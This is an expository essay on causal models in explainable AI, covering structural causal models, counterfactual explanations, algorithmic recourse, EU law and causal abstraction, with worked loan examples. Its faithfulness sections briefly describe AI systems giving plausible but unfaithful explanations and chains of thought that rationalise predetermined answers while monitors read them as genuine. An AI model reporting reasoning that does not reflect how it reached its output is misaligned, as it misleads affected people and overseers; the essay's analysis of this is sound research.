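# Causal models as a basis for AI systems that explain and justify their outputs

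## What a causal model is, and what it means to explain or justify an output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a system produced its output. Lenders, hospitals and universities act on the outputs of systems whose workings nobody can follow in detail, and the people affected want to know why. Interest in the field grew after the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme under that name in 2016, and European law has since taken up the same concern. But Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act defines what an explanation is.

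Many researchers now hold that an explanation of an output has to rest on a causal model, meaning a description of a system that can be used to work out what would have happened if something had been different. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications on the link between causality and explainable AI (XAI). Some treat the absence of causality as a defect of existing XAI methods, and some use XAI to suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test. Others treat causality as the basis for explanation, a view the reviewers share, and a few of these claim that having the causal model of a system already amounts to having the explanation. This leaves much unsettled, above all what the causal model should be a model of.

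### Structural causal models

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as a package of four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model.
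- V is a set of modelled variables, whose values come from other variables in the model.
- F is a set of functions, one for each modelled variable. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes in V, called its parents, and from some of the background variables.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables.

The right-hand side of each equation causally determines the left, not the reverse. Bareinboim and colleagues also assume that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. The values of the background variables U therefore determine the values of all the other variables in the model, so each setting of U represents one individual or situation. All the randomness in the model comes from the distribution P(U).

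Most of what follows uses a small loan example, simplified from one in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), a paper about what people can do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Income, I, depends only on background factors. Savings follow the equation S = 0.5 × I + U, where U represents everything other than income that affects a person's savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. The lender's system approves a loan if I + S ≥ 80. An applicant with I = 40 and S = 30 has a total of 70, so the system refuses the loan.

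An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and P(U) unchanged. For instance, do(S = 20) sets everyone's savings to 20, whatever they earn. Incomes stay the same, because savings do not affect income in the model.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The loan model is enough to answer all three kinds. Suppose that an applicant's income is 40 or 60 and U is 0 or 10, with all four combinations equally common. Savings are then 20, 30, 30 or 40.

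At the level of observing, the question is how likely approval is among applicants who have savings of 20. These applicants all earn 40 and have U = 0. Their total is 60, so the system refuses them all and the probability of approval is 0. At the level of intervening, the question is how likely approval would be if something set everybody's savings to 20. Applicants who earn 60 would then have a total of 80 and get the loan, so the probability is one half. The answers differ because low savings are a sign of low income, but changing people's savings does not change their income.

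Imagining otherwise means asking how a particular case that has already turned out one way would have turned out under different conditions. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) introduces the idea with a driver who took Sepulveda Boulevard home, needed an hour, and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. The hour is evidence, perhaps of unusually heavy traffic that day, so the driver should use it in the estimate. The do-operator cannot express this, because one would have to estimate the driving time while also treating it as known to be an hour. The textbook therefore uses a separate notation, Y_x(u), for the value that Y would have had in situation u if X had been x. This value is a counterfactual. Computing it takes three steps, shown here for the question of whether the refused applicant would have received the loan with an income of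 50.

1. Abduction uses what happened to work out the background variables. From 30 = 0.5 × 40 + U it follows that U = 10.
2. Action changes the model to fit the hypothesis. The equation for income gives way to I = 50.
3. Prediction runs the changed model with the background value from the first step. Savings become 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 35, the total is 85, and the system approves.

Abduction distinguishes this from an ordinary intervention. If one set every applicant's income to 50, their totals would be 75 + U, and the system would approve only the half with U = 10. For this applicant the answer is a definite yes, because the record of 40 and 30 implies that U = 10.

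The calculation assumes that U is the same in the imagined case as in the real one, which would be wrong if, say, the applicant's thrift came from being short of money. It also requires an equation that can be solved for U. Karimi and colleagues make this a formal condition, along with the absence of hidden common causes. If the evidence leaves several values of U possible, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is also probabilistic.

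An invented medical case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the levels can differ. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The figures differ because doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, and the drug helps resistant people and harms the rest. The counterfactual level also makes it possible to evaluate the doctors' choices. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while roughly nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the doctors chose well, although the drug does harm on average. An explanation of a patient's survival based only on the raw figures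 would get that average effect backwards.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all SCMs. However many loan records we have, we can't learn from them alone what a pay rise does to savings. We also need experiments or assumptions about what causes what.

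The main practical difficulty for causal explanation is obtaining the structural causal model (SCM). In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) remark that data almost never suffice to identify a full SCM, and that even if they did, the equations would often be too intricate to help a human reader. Work on recourse has mostly avoided the problem. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes the SCM is known, and leaves learning the causal graph, or allowing for uncertainty about it, to future research.

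### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

We can use an SCM to define explanation more exactly. Here, an explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. Lee and colleagues adopt the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and then address some complications that are not obvious from that definition.

A "why" question needs a contrast. If we ask why a lender refused one applicant but approved another with the same income, the answer is savings. If the approved applicant instead had the same savings, the answer is income. Both answers are true, but neither is *the* explanation until someone specifies the comparison.

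Changing one variable at a time can also miss causes. If it rains while a sprinkler is running, removing only one of them would leave the grass wet, so testing each separately finds that neither made it wet. Lee and colleagues therefore intervene on sets of variables together. They draw the alternative values from the population, which gives more weight to unusual causes. For example, a person who asks about a forest fire wants to hear about the lightning rather than the oxygen, which is a cause of every forest fire but is nearly always present.

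A justification, unlike an explanation, is an account of why an output is correct or acceptable, whether or not it describes how the system produced that output. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what AI researchers can learn from the social sciences, similarly describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe the actual process. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The stop is justified because it was the lawful and safe thing to do. An explanation would have to describe how the software got from its camera images to applying the brakes. The justification would hold even if the software had in fact braked for a shadow on the road.

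The loan example shows the reverse, an explanation that does not by itself justify the output. That 40 + 30 is less than 80 fully explains the refusal, but leaves open whether 80 is a sensible or lawful threshold. Tajouri and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, add a requirement that Miller does not. They hold that justifications give reasons meant to make a decision acceptable, and that the test is whether the people who receive the decision consider it justified. A decision can be correct without being acceptable to them, or vice versa. An old philosophical dispute about whether reasons are causes underlies both standards.

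An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe this problem with two terms from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. In their example, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful when a separate component of the system writes it, having been trained on human-written explanations. If the lender added such a component, it might tell the refused applicant that the reason was a short employment history, because that reason is common in refusal letters, even though the system that made the decision only added income to savings. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful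 explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the system's reasoning.

A faithful explanation is also different from a sound argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by Oana-Maria Camburu against confusing the two. For example, a system that had memorised 17 × 24 = 408 could print a correct long multiplication with its answer. The multiplication would justify 408, but it would be unfaithful as an explanation because the system had recalled the number instead of calculating it.

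Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process of a large network directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, but a test of it must at least be one that the explanation could fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. Some popular methods have done badly by that standard. Researchers replaced a network's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, with random ones and found that these methods still produced the same explanations, which therefore did not describe the network.

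Causal models also matter here because an explanation implies something about other cases. The letter about employment history implies that a longer history would have changed the decision. Lengthening the history and running the system again, with the rest of the application unchanged, still produces a refusal, so the letter's explanation is wrong.

### What the causal model could describe

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the boldest case for causal models. The paper divides the questions of XAI into those about the data, those about how the system works and those about single decisions, and gives two theorems stating that the true SCM is sufficient and necessary for answering them all. The necessity theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true SCM predicts, and assumes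 that the questions are rich enough to distinguish any two SCMs. Under these conditions a wrong SCM must fail on at least one question, but someone with a single question may not need the whole true model. Karimi presents the result as an ideal to approximate, much as statisticians treat the best possible classifier, and accepts that correlational methods may be enough when the aim is only to spot patterns or biases.

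Karimi distinguishes an SCM of the world from an SCM of the AI system, so "the true SCM" could refer to either. The loan example combines the two. The equation S = 0.5 × I + U is a claim about people and their money, while the rule I + S ≥ 80 is a claim about the lender's software. Either claim could be correct even if the other is badly wrong.

Proposals for algorithmic recourse emphasize causal relationships in the world. Karimi and colleagues want to tell a rejected loan applicant what to do next, which depends as much on how a pay rise would affect the applicant's savings as on the lender's rule.

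Other proposals describe only how the system's outputs vary with its inputs, without modeling the world. The best-known kind, called a "counterfactual explanation", reports the smallest change to an input that would have flipped the output. The name is unfortunate because, as Carloni and colleagues rightly note, this is quite distinct from a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. It involves no abduction and no equations for the world. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also work with inputs and outputs, but their explanations are text. They count a text as faithful if a second AI model, given the text, can correctly predict the first model's answer to an altered question. This property is called counterfactual simulatability.

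A neural network's internal computation is also a causal system. In Karimi's description, the network's layers and outputs are the modelled variables, and the particular input supplies the background values. The system is unusually open because its equations are the program, so researchers don't need to infer them from data, and they can overwrite any internal value and observe the effects. But a list of billions of small numerical steps explains nothing to a human reader. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed the theory of causal abstraction, in which researchers look for a simple causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. For a network that had learned the lender's rule, the simple model might have just one intermediate variable, the total of income and savings.

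Some AI systems write out their reasoning, which is another candidate for an explanation of their outputs. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps the model writes on the way to an answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write these steps before it answers, mostly through training that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Some reasoning models write a long exploratory passage first and then a tidier set of steps. A chain of thought looks like an explanation, and Hase and Potts observe that both people and automated monitors read it as one, although it can also use evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems settled in advance.

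In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) treat the written text itself as a structural causal model whose variables are the instruction, the exploratory thinking, the written steps and the answer. Since every token can depend on everything before it, the answer may depend on the steps, on the instruction directly, or on both. Researchers can find out which by intervening on one part while holding the others fixed. Fu, Bao and colleagues consider the ideal structure to be one in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. They worry most about the structure in which the instruction produces both the answer and the steps, and the steps have no effect on the answer.

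Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, expresses its causal model as hypotheses in words. It estimates how probable a statement is and can show the hypotheses behind its estimate. Those hypotheses are about the world, so they bear directly on whether the statement is true. They may also describe how the system reached its estimate, depending on how it was built and trained.

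## Counterfactual explanations with and without a causal model of the world

A lender can explain a refusal using only its own rule, or it can also model how people's incomes and savings affect each other. Researchers who explain outputs by counterfactuals disagree about whether this causal model is necessary. In the loan example, the applicant's required pay rise is 10 if the method uses only the lender's rule, and about 6.7 if it also models the applicant's finances.

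### Explanation as a cause the listener did not know

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know for certain but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as this refusal, as opposed to a general tendency. Halpern later simplified the definition of actual cause, and Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, adopts the later version. In it, the fact X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

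1. X = x is true and the event happened.
2. For some other value x′, and some set of other variables held at their actual values, setting X to x′ would have prevented the event. The set of other variables may be empty.
3. X contains no superfluous variables.

With savings held at 30, the applicant would have received the loan if their income had been 50, so their income of 40 is an actual cause of the refusal. Their savings of 30 are also an actual cause, by the same reasoning with income held at 40.

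Holding other variables fixed makes a difference when a second cause would have produced the same outcome in the absence of the first. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) imagines an employer where Billy rejects every religious candidate and Cindy rejects all the others. A religious candidate who was rejected would still have been rejected if they were not religious, because Cindy would then have objected. But if we hold fixed that Cindy did not object and suppose the candidate was not religious, nobody objects and the candidate gets the job. Religion therefore counts as an actual cause of the rejection, as it surely should.

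Whether a cause is also an explanation depends on the listener. Halpern and Pearl represent what the listener knows by the set of situations that the listener considers possible. X = x explains an event to that listener if:

- the event happens in all of these situations, so that the listener accepts that it happened;
- X = x meets the first two conditions for an actual cause in every one of these situations where it is true;
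- X contains nothing superfluous;
- X = x is true in some of these situations and false in others, so that the listener learns something.

Suppose the applicant knows the lender's rule and that the income on file is 40, but is unsure whether the savings on file are 20 or 30. The savings of 30 then explain the refusal. The income of 40 is equally a cause, but it doesn't explain the refusal because the applicant already knew it.

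An explanation can also include part of the causal model. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who worked in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. His job explains the cancer to someone who knows that asbestos is dangerous, but someone who knows only about the job needs to be told how asbestos fibres cause cancer. Likewise, an applicant who knows both figures on file but not the rule needs to be told the rule.

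Miller adds the contrast that "why" questions usually imply. The question becomes "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the listener expected. The answer pairs a cause of P with the different value that would have helped to cause Q, and leaves out anything P and Q have in common. In Miller's example, a program that identifies small animals from their features classifies an image as a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger and has four wings where a fly would have two. Its six legs also helped to cause the answer "bee", but the explanation omits them because a fly has six legs too. For the refused applicant, one such answer is that savings were 30 where approval needed 40.

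Miller separately treats questions that compare two real cases, such as why the lender refused one applicant but approved another. These questions also cover changes to the system itself. If the lender refused an application in March but approved one with the same figures in June because its software had changed, the explanation pairs the old rule with the new one.

This leaves open whether the causal model should describe the program or the world. Miller points out that an animal's legs do not make it a spider, since its genes are responsible for both. But the number of legs does cause the program to answer "spider", and a structural causal model (SCM) of the program can represent that without any biology. Halpern and Pearl's definition works equally well on the lender's rule alone and on a larger model in which savings depend on income.

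### The smallest change that flips the output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explanations that do not use a model of the world. In its standard example, a letter tells an applicant that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have received one with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation changes the values of some inputs and states what the output would have been with all other inputs unchanged. It describes how the system's output depends on its inputs, and this dependence may have little to do with reality. If a lender's system favoured Capricorns, a correct explanation would mention the applicant's star sign.

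Many different changes could flip an output, so the method looks for the smallest. Let x be the person's data, f the trained system, y′ the desired output and x′ the altered data. The problem is to find

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises altered data x′ for which the system's output differs from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real data. In practice, one solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This procedure adjusts the data while the system stays fixed, which is the reverse of the usual training procedure, and the same software can do both.

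The explanation depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance between people's values and the median), then adding up the results. A change then counts for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding absolute rather than squared changes also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few inputs.

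In the loan example's population, where incomes are 40 or 60 and savings are 20, 30, 30 or 40, the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 5 for savings. Raising income by 10 adds 10/10 = 1 to the distance, while raising savings by 10 adds 10/5 = 2, so the search changes only income. If we treat the total of income and savings as the system's score and 80 as the target, the search gives an income of 45 when λ is 0.01, 49.5 when λ is 0.1 and 49.95 when λ is 1. As λ increases, the income approaches 50, a rise of 10.

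A test on law students shows that the method is promising but depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They chose data known to produce a bias against Black students, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average predicted grade. Ordinary squared distance gave absurd answers. It assigned one student a race of 0.9, though the variable can only be 0 or 1, and when the researchers restricted race to those values, the same student needed a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance and the same restriction, the answers made sense. White students needed only a different exam score, while each Black student needed a different score and a change of race to white.

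That is good evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn against the reverse inference, that the network ignored race if an explanation doesn't mention it. The explanations for the white students never mention race, yet the same network produced their predictions. A counterfactual of this kind shows one way to change the output and leaves out whatever else the output depends on. In the hiring case, it would show nothing about religion, because changing religion does not change the result.

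Still, the method is simple to compute and its results are easy to read. Anyone with access to the system can check an explanation by entering the altered data. The lender can keep its software secret, since the letter gives only one combination of inputs that would have passed. Wachter and colleagues also argue that people can use these explanations to understand a decision, contest it, and see what they might change to get a better result, without learning how the system works inside.

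They give two reasons for leaving out causal relations between the inputs. One is that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a layperson. The other, which gets too little attention, is that people often use an explanation to look for mistakes in their data. Suppose the applicant has savings of 40 but a clerk typed 30. Correcting the entry does not affect the income on file. The equation S = 0.5 × I + U describes how people come to have savings, and typing errors do not follow it. For finding such errors, "with all other inputs unchanged" is the right assumption.

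The smallest change can still be useless as an explanation. Image recognition researchers look for tiny changes to a picture that make a system misclassify it, and Wachter and colleagues note that this is essentially the same calculation as finding a counterfactual explanation. People often can't tell the altered picture from the original, so the result explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an explanation must describe a world that is possible as well as close, and that nobody yet had a reliable way to ensure this for images.

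### Properties that no explainer can combine

No single method can fix all such problems, because some desirable properties of counterfactual explanations conflict. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine such properties and identifies seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy for every classifier and every input.

Some of the seven follow almost immediately from the definitions. A method cannot, for example, always return a non-empty explanation that consists only of the person's actual data and also contains none of it. Others are less obvious, such as the conflict between always giving an explanation, citing only facts about the case, and guaranteeing that any change to the cited facts would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper's running example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot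 days. It chooses the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

On a freezing day, a program chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Citing the temperature does not explain the choice, because the program would also choose the cinema on a mild day. Citing the friend's interest in reading does not explain it either, because the program would also choose the cinema for a climber in freezing weather. Citing both facts fails too, because the program would choose the cinema for a skier on a mild day. The method must either give no explanation for this case or give up its guarantee.

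A similar conflict affects explanations that propose new values. For example, a grant might be open to people who have a job or a university place but not both. The advice "get a job" would work for an applicant who has neither, but not if the applicant also enrolled at a university. No set of new values guarantees this applicant the grant whatever happens to the rest of the application.

Amgoud and Cooper show that the consistent combinations of properties lead to five types of counterfactual explanation. Some give the present facts on which a decision depends, while others give new values that would change it, and each kind may apply to a single case or to the system's behaviour as a whole. Nearly all existing methods belong to one type, which gives new values for a single case but does not guarantee that they will change the decision if other inputs change too. The framework treats every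 combination of input values as possible, so it does not represent dependencies between inputs, such as the effect of income on savings. Its results concern only the system's inputs and outputs, not causes in the world.

### What European law asks for

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind, which they argued in 2017 contained no binding right to an explanation of individual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since read it more broadly. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), also known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, a person in this position has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, which must enable them to understand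 and challenge it.

According to Data Protection Hub's summary of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which personal data it used and how. Sending the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court also mentioned counterfactual information about how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Trade secrecy does not automatically excuse the company from explaining, since a court can examine the secrets in closed proceedings.

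This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. The counterfactual information concerns changes to the data used in the decision, and the court did not require a model of how a change in someone's life would alter several of those data at once. That fits the purpose of the explanation, because a person challenging a credit score needs to know how the company used the data and whether the data were right. Someone who wants to know how to get the loan next year also needs to know how changes in their life would affect the data.

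### From explaining a decision to advising the applicant

In the nearest-input explanation, an income of 50 would have been enough for our applicant with savings still at 30. But if the applicant's income rises, savings will rise too. For this applicant U = 10, so savings are 0.5 × I + 10 and the total is 1.5 × I + 10, which reaches 80 when I is about 46.7. The applicant therefore needs a pay rise of about 6.7, and the letter's figure of 10 is 50% higher than that.

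Causal recourse includes this reasoning in the search. Wachter and colleagues look for the nearest input that the system would approve. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera instead look for the action that would lead to approval with the least effort, using the SCM to compute each action's effects by abduction, action and prediction. In the loan example, both methods recommend a higher income and differ only in how much higher.

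Ignoring the causal link made the advice too demanding in this example, but it can also make the advice fail. Suppose that better-paid jobs are in expensive cities, so that each extra unit of income reduces savings by 0.5. A rise of 10 would bring income to 50 and savings to 25, for a total of 75, and the lender would refuse again. The applicant would need a rise of 20. Karimi gives the example of advice to get more education, which also makes a person older and affects their salary, so nobody can follow a recommendation that holds age and salary fixed.

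Beckers draws a general distinction between explanations of the model and action-guiding explanations. An explanation of the model shows why a system gave this output for this input, which helps people audit the system or decide whether to trust it. An action-guiding explanation describes what would happen if someone took a particular action. Because actions take place in the world, where changing one thing changes others, this kind of explanation needs a causal model of the part of the world that the system makes predictions about.

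Beckers illustrates the difference with a bank whose wealthy customers rent safety deposit boxes. Everyone in the records who has a box also got a loan, so a program trained on those records might learn to predict loans from boxes alone. The box would then correctly explain the program's prediction, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent one. This assumes that the program only predicts the bank's decision. If the program made the decision, renting a box would get the applicant a loan, at least until the bank noticed that such loans were not being repaid. The applicant's best action thus depends on how the decision is actually made as well as on what increases savings.

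An explanation that takes the causal link into account can still mislead. An applicant who hears that an income of 46.7 is enough may conclude that savings no longer matter and spend some of them. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which variables it holds fixed and which ones people must leave alone for it to remain true. For our applicant, the complete explanation would be that an income of 46.7 instead of 40 would have led to approval, provided that savings were left to grow with income as before. This is longer than the letter that Wachter and colleagues have in mind, but it prevents a misunderstanding that could lead to rejection.

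Beckers proves that if no input to the system causes any other input, then holding the other inputs fixed and letting them respond lead to the same counterfactual explanations. Beckers adds that this condition rarely holds in practice. It does hold for independent mistakes in a record, which is why the method of Wachter and colleagues suits someone who is checking their data, but it fails for pay rises because they affect other inputs. Beckers assumes a complete, deterministic causal model, and admits that such models are notoriously hard to obtain.

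### Whether an explanation needs the true causal model

Karimi's two theorems extend the case for causal models from advice to explanation in general. They concern six questions:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the system turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make this particular decision?
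- Why would the decision have been different if the input had been different?

According to the sufficiency theorem, the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely if there are no causal loops or hidden common causes. The proof assigns each question to a level of Pearl's ladder of causation, and an SCM can be used to answer questions at every level.

That is correct, but it shows only that the answers can be computed from the model, not that a person could use them. By Halpern and Pearl's definition, handing someone the whole model would usually be a poor explanation, because most of it would be irrelevant or already known to them. Karimi accepts part of this point, and notes that even a perfect SCM of an image's pixels would not help anyone until somebody translated it into concepts people understand.

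The necessity theorem counts a model as different from the true SCM if any equation or the distribution of the background variables differs, and it assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. This assumption fails in the loan example if we replace U with U′ = 10 − U, a background variable that measures what people fail to save. The savings equation becomes S = 0.5 × I + 10 − U′, with U′ equal to 0 or 10 equally often. This is formally a different SCM, but it gives the same answers as the original to every question about income, savings and approval, whether about observations, interventions or individual cases. The theorem therefore holds only if we treat such relabelled models as the same. This technical fix does not undermine Karimi's main point, since both versions describe the same causes.

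The demand for exact answers to all six questions matters more. Suppose a researcher gets the savings equation right but believes 90% of people have U = 10, when only half do. The researcher's model is wrong about how savings are distributed in the population. But each applicant's record reveals their U, so the model still gives every applicant the right advice.

Errors in the equation itself do affect the advice, but in different ways. The table shows the pay rise a researcher would recommend under different beliefs about how much savings grow with income (the true figure is 0.5), and what would happen if the applicant got exactly that rise.

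| Assumed growth in savings per 1 of extra income | Recommended pay rise | Actual total afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (savings do not respond) | 10 | 85 | Approved |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 80.7 | Approved |
| 0.5 (true) | 6.7 | 80 | Approved |
| 0.6 | 6.25 | 79.4 | Refused |

The top row shows the advice that results from ignoring the causal link. A slightly wrong causal model can give much better advice, which supports Karimi's view that approximate causal models are worth having. But a model that overstates the link does more harm than no model, because the applicant gets the pay rise and still does not get the loan. The lender's software would have passed an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 30, whatever the researcher believes about savings. It therefore seems sensible to give people that fact as the explanation, and to offer the causal estimate separately as advice,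 with its assumptions and a margin for error.

Karimi answers the charge that the theorems are circular by saying that they define an ideal against which to judge real methods. The paper applies this standard to LIME, a popular method that explains an output by varying the inputs independently and fitting a simple formula to the results. When inputs depend on each other, LIME tests the system on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as very high incomes with no savings. Its formula may then reflect the system's arbitrary behaviour on cases absent from its training data, a failure that the causal view makes easy to predict.

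Karimi also argues that causal models hold up better when circumstances change, because usually only one mechanism changes at a time. If the lender raises its threshold from 80 to 90, the savings equation stays the same, and it is easy to calculate the new required income, about 53.3. A purely statistical summary of who got loans in the past would be out of date.

### Finding the model

The loan example also shows why the causal model is hard to obtain. Loan records would show that people with higher incomes have more savings. This could be because income produces savings, because savings produce income through interest and dividends, or because both grow with age. In the first case, the applicant needs an income rise of 6.7. In the other two, a pay rise doesn't change savings, so the applicant needs the full 10.

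Karimi lists the reasons why data alone often cannot settle such questions. Several causal graphs can imply the same statistical dependencies, and even unlimited data would not be enough to distinguish them without experiments or further assumptions about the form of the equations. Most discovery methods assume no hidden common causes, and an unrecorded one, such as age in this example, can make them report a direct link that does not exist. They also usually assume that statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure, rather than two effects that happen to cancel out. According to Karimi, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of variables. The search for the right graph is also NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast in all cases.

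An experiment could determine the direction of a link, but lenders cannot raise people's pay at random to see how much they save. Karimi concedes that the theorems appear to replace one hard problem with another just as hard. The paper argues that researchers should work on the hard problem openly instead of producing more explanation methods with no agreed way to judge them. In the meantime, it recommends partial models that draw on what experts already know, tests of how much an explanation changes when the model changes slightly, and systems that let users correct the causal assumptions.

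This programme is reasonable for fields such as medicine, where experts know many of the causes and can run trials, but it is less convincing as a general requirement. The applicant who suspects a typing error, for example, does not need a causal model of how people come to save money.

Karimi also discusses a different objection, that SCMs may be the wrong format for human explanations. Psychologists such as Tobias Gerstenberg and Joshua Tenenbaum have argued that people reason with intuitive theories, which are richer than a list of variables and equations. When people watch billiard balls, for example, they think in terms of objects, forces and friction. They easily ask what would have happened if one ball had not been there, whereas an SCM starts from a fixed set of variables and has no simple way to remove an object. People also ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had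 acted differently. An applicant might well ask whether a reasonable lender would have refused, which no value of I or S can express.

The objection weakens the case for stating explanations as SCMs more than it weakens the claim that explanations are causal. Intuitive theories are also about causes, and Karimi says that SCMs are only one suitable framework. One response is to build models in layers, with coarse variables that match people's concepts on top of more detailed ones. Karimi considers this promising but unfinished, and reports that some critics expect it to require different tools, such as probabilistic programs or physics-based simulations.

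## Explaining a network by a causal model of its own computation

A neural network's computation is much easier to study than people's finances, because its equations are already known. A researcher can record any activation (the number that a unit, or neuron, produces for a given input), overwrite it, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this with an imaginary neuroscience in which researchers could record and alter a brain's activity without limit. Researchers who study artificial networks are in that position, and their main constraint is how much computation their tools require. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, a prime example of successful and exact causal discovery.

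An explanation of this kind would describe the process that actually produced the output, and other researchers could check it by experiment. But access to a network's computation is not enough to understand it. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that even perfect access to a brain would leave us far from understanding thought. Causal abstraction therefore aims to find a simpler causal model of the computation.

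### Testing for a hidden step

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes P = a + b and then adds c. Correct sums are not evidence for this hypothesis, because a network that first computed b + c would give the same sums. The hypothesis is about an intermediate step, so a test has to intervene on that step.

Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues do this with an interchange intervention, which researchers who study language models often call activation patching. It takes three runs:

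1. Run the network on a base input, here (1, 2, 3). The answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, here (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that supposedly carry P, which should be 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.

If the hypothesis is right, the network adds the transplanted 9 to the base input's c = 3 and outputs 12. Neither input produces 12 by itself (the source input sums to 15).

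A single output of 12 is weak evidence for a + b because each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so transplanting b + c (1 + 11) or a + c would also give 12. The source (2, 7, 10) distinguishes the three hypotheses. Transplanting a + b should again give 12, but b + c would give 18 and a + c would give 14. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output after the transplant matches the hypothesis's prediction.

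The theory of causal abstraction defines what such tests are meant to establish. Geiger and colleagues call the detailed system L and the simple model H. One translation, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and another, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

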